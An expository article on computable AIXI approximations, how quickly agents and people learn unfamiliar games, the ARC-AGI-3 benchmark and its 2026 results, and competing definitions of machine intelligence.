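Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers have built computable agents based on it and counted how many moves these agents need to learn simple games. Others have studied how quickly people learn unfamiliar games and what slows them down.

### An agent that averages over context trees

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent averages over context trees instead of all programs, and it samples possible futures instead of searching them all.

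The agent reads and writes everything in bits. In tic-tac-toe, each cycle has 4 bits for the agent's move, 18 for the board and 3 for the reward. A context tree predicts the next bit from the bits just before it. It branches on the most recent bit, then on the one before that, and so on until it reaches a leaf. The leaf counts the zeros and ones that have followed those preceding bits in the past. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the probability it assigns to the next bit being 1 is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. For example, three ones and no zeros give 0.875.

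Some trees look further back than others. There are 458,330 possible trees with a maximum depth of five bits and more than 200 billion with a maximum depth of six. The agent used depths from 32 to 96. An algorithm called context-tree weighting averages over all these trees without listing them. At each node above the maximum depth, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to branching further:

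$$P_w(s)=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{leaf}}(s)+\tfrac12\,P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s).$$

Here $s$ is a context, $P_{\text{leaf}}(s)$ is the probability that a single leaf would assign to all the bits seen in that context, and $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts that extend $s$ one bit further back. At the maximum depth, $P_w$ is $P_{\text{leaf}}$. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path through the tree, so updating a tree of depth 96 changes 97 nodes.

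The result is a Bayesian mixture, so the earlier bounds apply to it. It favors small trees because each decision to stop or branch adds one bit to the tree's description. A tree with 1,000 leaves involves at most 1,999 such decisions. Each leaf is a coin of unknown bias, and learning that bias adds about 6 bits of log loss over 1,000 visits. If a tree of this size describes the environment, the agent's extra log loss is at most about 8,000 bits over a million predictions.

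This class is very large, but few games fit it well. A tree can't skip bits, so to use the bit 20 places back in every context, it must also branch on the 19 more recent bits, which takes about a million leaves. A tree also can't express the general rule that three in a row wins wherever the row lies, which a short program can express once for all eight lines. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would need a prohibitive amount of experience whenever accurate prediction requires a large tree.

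The other half of the agent is its planner. An exact calculation nine cycles ahead in tic-tac-toe would have to cover more than $10^{53}$ sequences of moves and percepts. The planner simulates at most a few thousand of them, drawing the percepts from the agent's model. In each simulation, the planner favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a position it hasn't met, it plays at random to the end of the planning horizon and adds the total reward to the averages for the moves that led there. More simulations bring these averages closer to the exact values under the agent's model, but can't correct a wrong model.

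### Cycles needed for near-optimal play

Veness and colleagues let the agent learn while it chose many of its moves at random. They then turned off the random moves and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table lists the amounts of experience and search with which the agent played at or near the optimum.

| Game | Bits per cycle | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Search time per move |
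|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 6 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| 4 × 4 grid with a hidden position | 4 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | 8 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. Scissors breaks even on average against random play and loses to rock one time in three. A cycle of this strategy therefore lasts four rounds on average, three with scissors and one with paper, and gains one point, which gives 1/4 of a point per round. The agent achieved this average, while a simpler planner that used the same learning method but didn't build a search tree averaged only 0.20, perhaps because it undervalued a loss that sets up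 a certain win.

Against a tic-tac-toe opponent that moves at random, the agent averaged 0.60 points per move. A win is worth 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67. If a game takes about five moves, 500,000 cycles is around 100,000 games, many more than the 5,478 reachable positions (765 if rotations and reflections count as the same). Learning takes this many games partly because the tree does not account for symmetry, so the agent has to learn each rotated board separately.

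Learning Kuhn poker took ten times as many cycles as learning tic-tac-toe, even though Kuhn poker has only three cards and the agent makes a single decision per hand. Luck is a likely reason. Against this opponent, which plays an equilibrium strategy, the best possible average is 1/18 of a chip per hand. If a typical hand wins or loses one chip, the average over 324 hands fluctuates by about 1/18. Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many hands. As in the earlier estimates of bits per game, the random deal means that a result gives much less information about good play than it otherwise could.

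Such an agent could manage with fewer cycles than these counts. Veness and colleagues set a schedule under which it was still choosing about 90% of its moves at random at the end of its 10,000 cycles of rock-paper-scissors, and about 61% at the end of its tic-tac-toe training. AIXI explores when it calculates that the information will benefit it later. That calculation needs a long planning horizon, which would have taken too much computation for the computable agent, so it made random moves instead. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how fast the agent's model improved than of how well AIXI would explore.

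The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent didn't know the layout of the 17 × 17 maze and could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, the smell of food, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts that chased it. It didn't learn to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. Each cycle took 26 bits and the trees used only the last 96 bits, so the agent could remember fewer than four moves, which may explain its trouble in corridors.

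Across the benchmark tasks, the agent did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. The tests have changed little since then. In 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI* compared a new agent with this one on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and the 4 × 4 grid. The new agent also uses context-tree weighting, with the same depth and horizon, but it predicts its future reward directly and so needs no tree search.

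### Changing the class in a small world

Context trees fit most games poorly, so it is useful to know how much faster an agent learns with a class designed for its world. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared agents and classes in small grid worlds. An agent loses 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. Some tiles are dispensers that give 100 points with a fixed probability. The agent sees only whether there are walls next to it, so a dispenser looks like an empty tile.

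In one of their two classes, the agent knows everything except where the dispenser is. A 10 × 10 grid then has 100 possible environments, and finding the right one takes at most 6.6 bits of log loss. In the other class, the agent also has to learn the layout of the walls, the number of dispensers and how often each one gives a reward.

The broader class has too many layouts to list. Even with only two kinds of tile, a 6 × 6 grid has $2^{36}$ layouts, or about 70 billion. The prediction bound for a class of that size is only 36 bits, but the weights wouldn't fit in the computer's memory. Aslanides and colleagues therefore treated the tiles as independent and kept a separate estimate for each one, using Laplace's rule for the payouts. An update then takes the same time however large the grid is, whereas the narrower class needs one update for every possible location.

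Their version of AIXI did worse with the broader class, probably because the agent learns less from each move. In the narrower class there is exactly one dispenser, so each visit to a tile that gives no reward makes every other tile more likely to be the dispenser. In the broader class the tiles are independent, so the same visit gives no information about the others. The broader class does, however, require less computation.

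They also tested agents that seek information instead of points. One is rewarded for becoming less uncertain about the environment, and two others for percepts they considered improbable. An agent that values improbable percepts could keep rolling dice forever, because no amount of learning makes the next roll predictable, while one that values reduced uncertainty gets no more reward from rolling once it knows the odds.

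### What people bring to a new game

People learn many video games in a few minutes, far faster than the context-tree agent learned tic-tac-toe. They start with years of experience of objects, gravity, doors and ladders. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues removed the cues that let players use this experience, to try to find out how much it contributes.

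Researchers built a simple platform game and made versions with the same underlying structure but different pictures. In some versions, ladders or enemies no longer looked like ladders or enemies. In others, players couldn't easily tell which parts of the screen were objects, or whether things that looked alike behaved alike. Players solved the original in about two minutes, but took more than twenty when they couldn't use some kinds of prior knowledge. General expectations, such as that objects matter and that similar-looking things act similarly, were critical for playing efficiently.

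Changing the pictures needn't make the environment's program much longer, so the universal learner's limit on prediction errors might hardly change. People, however, took ten times as long to learn the game. They had been using something much closer to a class prior, and the new pictures no longer matched it. Some of the slowdown may come from the strain of looking at a confusing screen, which would make the effect of prior knowledge seem larger than it is.

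An agent can also start with such a prior. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a Bayesian agent with a prior over theories of how a game might work. A theory is a short program that specifies the kinds of object in the game, how each kind moves, what happens when two objects touch, and how the player wins or loses. EMPA updates its beliefs about these rules as it plays, sets goals that would reveal missing rules, and plans by simulating the game.

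Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA's learning curve with people's on 90 Atari-style games. EMPA learned about as efficiently as people did, within minutes of play, and its exploration resembled theirs in some detail. Touching an unfamiliar object can immediately reveal a rule of the game, even if no points are at stake, so EMPA could learn before a game ended.

The comparison gave EMPA an advantage. The researchers wrote its theories in much the same kind of language that defined the games, and they gave it a list of objects instead of raw pixels. EMPA was therefore searching a class of environments that almost certainly contained the true one. The experiment shows that a prior of this kind is enough for human-like speed, but it doesn't prove that people have the same prior. In passive prediction, a universal learner without this prior would have an overhead of at most K(C), roughly the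 length of the game language's description. But EMPA has to act, and no similar bound limits how many extra games a universal agent might need.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of an action

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests current AI systems on games they shouldn't have seen before. François Chollet created the ARC series, and the ARC Prize Foundation maintains it. Each game appears on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, comes without instructions and has several levels that combine its rules in increasingly difficult ways. *Schema* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test agents that learn by writing programs, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private games for a competition.

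If a person needed $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needed $a$, the system scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a person who takes 10 actions and a system that takes 100, so the system scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The score measures the use of trials and ignores computation. Each action also returns a picture of 4,096 cells, which can give far more information than a result at the end of a game.

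The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that, at the launch, people had solved all 135 games without instructions, while the best AI system scored 0.37%. Scores were then measured against the second-best of ten first-time players and capped at 100% per level. The paper now describes an "upper-median" human count and allows up to 115% per level, so the earliest scores aren't exactly comparable with later ones.

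The gap closed within the year. ARC Prize's own table, *Results*, lists a top score of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026. That score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 scored 100% with the Provider Adapter harness but 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported a Standard score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model.

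If a system finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 81.2% would mean it used about 11% more actions than the human standard. The actual results are probably less even, because one unfinished level can lower the score as much as many slightly inefficient ones.

The harnesses differ mostly in memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at zero, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. A learner that loses part of its history may have to use actions to rediscover a rule. An ideal Bayesian learner never has this problem, because its weights depend on everything it has seen.

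A system can score high by learning during the game or by using what it already knew, and the score alone doesn't separate the two. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't, much as a prior built for one class can fail in another. Prior knowledge may also have contributed to Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it trained on the test games themselves. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a separate private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor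 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

The human standard has a prior built into it too, since at least some of people's speed on ARC-AGI-3 seems to come from being good at interpreting pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rebuilt five of the public games as text, with short strings in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer actions than the model, as they do on the originals. A preview version of the same model had scored 0.37% on the official benchmark. However, five games are a small sample, the model may have seen the original games in training, and some of the puzzles were too spatial to copy exactly.

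### Which environments should count

How impressive these results are depends on which environments a measure of intelligence should include. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's answer, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is all computable ones. They define the intelligence of a policy π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Simple environments count for more, but no computable environment counts for nothing. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

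The games people play hardly affect an agent's score Υ. If their total weight is $2^{-1000}$, an agent that fails at all of them loses at most $2^{-1000}$ from its score, which it could make up with a tiny improvement in some trivial environment. Υ is therefore almost useless for predicting how fast a system will learn a new board game.

Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and that the useful range for comparisons with people is the tasks people can do. Within that range, he measures how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skill. A developer can get a high score on almost any fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a fair test has to account for both. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to do this by using new games and counting actions. Ben Goertzel's related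 proposal in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) keeps the weighted sum but replaces the universal weights with the probabilities of the environments and goals an agent is likely to face. A second version of his measure also accounts for how much computation the agent uses.

Legg and Hutter can reply that such a measure rewards resemblance to people. A system that learned quickly in a world unlike ours would get no credit for it. The text versions of ARC-AGI-3 games partly support this reply, since people had no advantage on them. Somebody also has to choose the tasks, and a developer who knows which ones were chosen can build a prior for them. A universal learner doesn't need anyone to choose tasks, and in prediction this adds only a fixed overhead.

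The best answer from the other side is that the universal measure also depends on a choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter showed that changing the machine can move AIXI's score under this measure almost anywhere in the range that policies can achieve, and they concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. The fixed overhead also doesn't carry over to agents that have to act. Even in prediction, the overhead comes at the start, and the first few minutes are what matter when someone picks up a new game.

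Chollet and Goertzel seem to have the more useful measure for predicting how fast a system will learn human games. But the experiments can't show that the universal prior learns such games slowly, because none of the learners used it. Context trees give no weight to most computable environments. EMPA and the agents in the grid worlds used classes that their designers chose for the task. People and language models start with a vast amount of earlier experience that nobody has measured in bits, so one can't subtract it from their results.

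Approximating the universal prior more closely wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the approximation learned a game slowly, the cause might be the prior, the reference machine or the approximation error, which can be very large in a rare class. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to fix a reference machine and compare the approximation's predictions with the exact predictions of M on that machine, but no program can compute those exact predictions.
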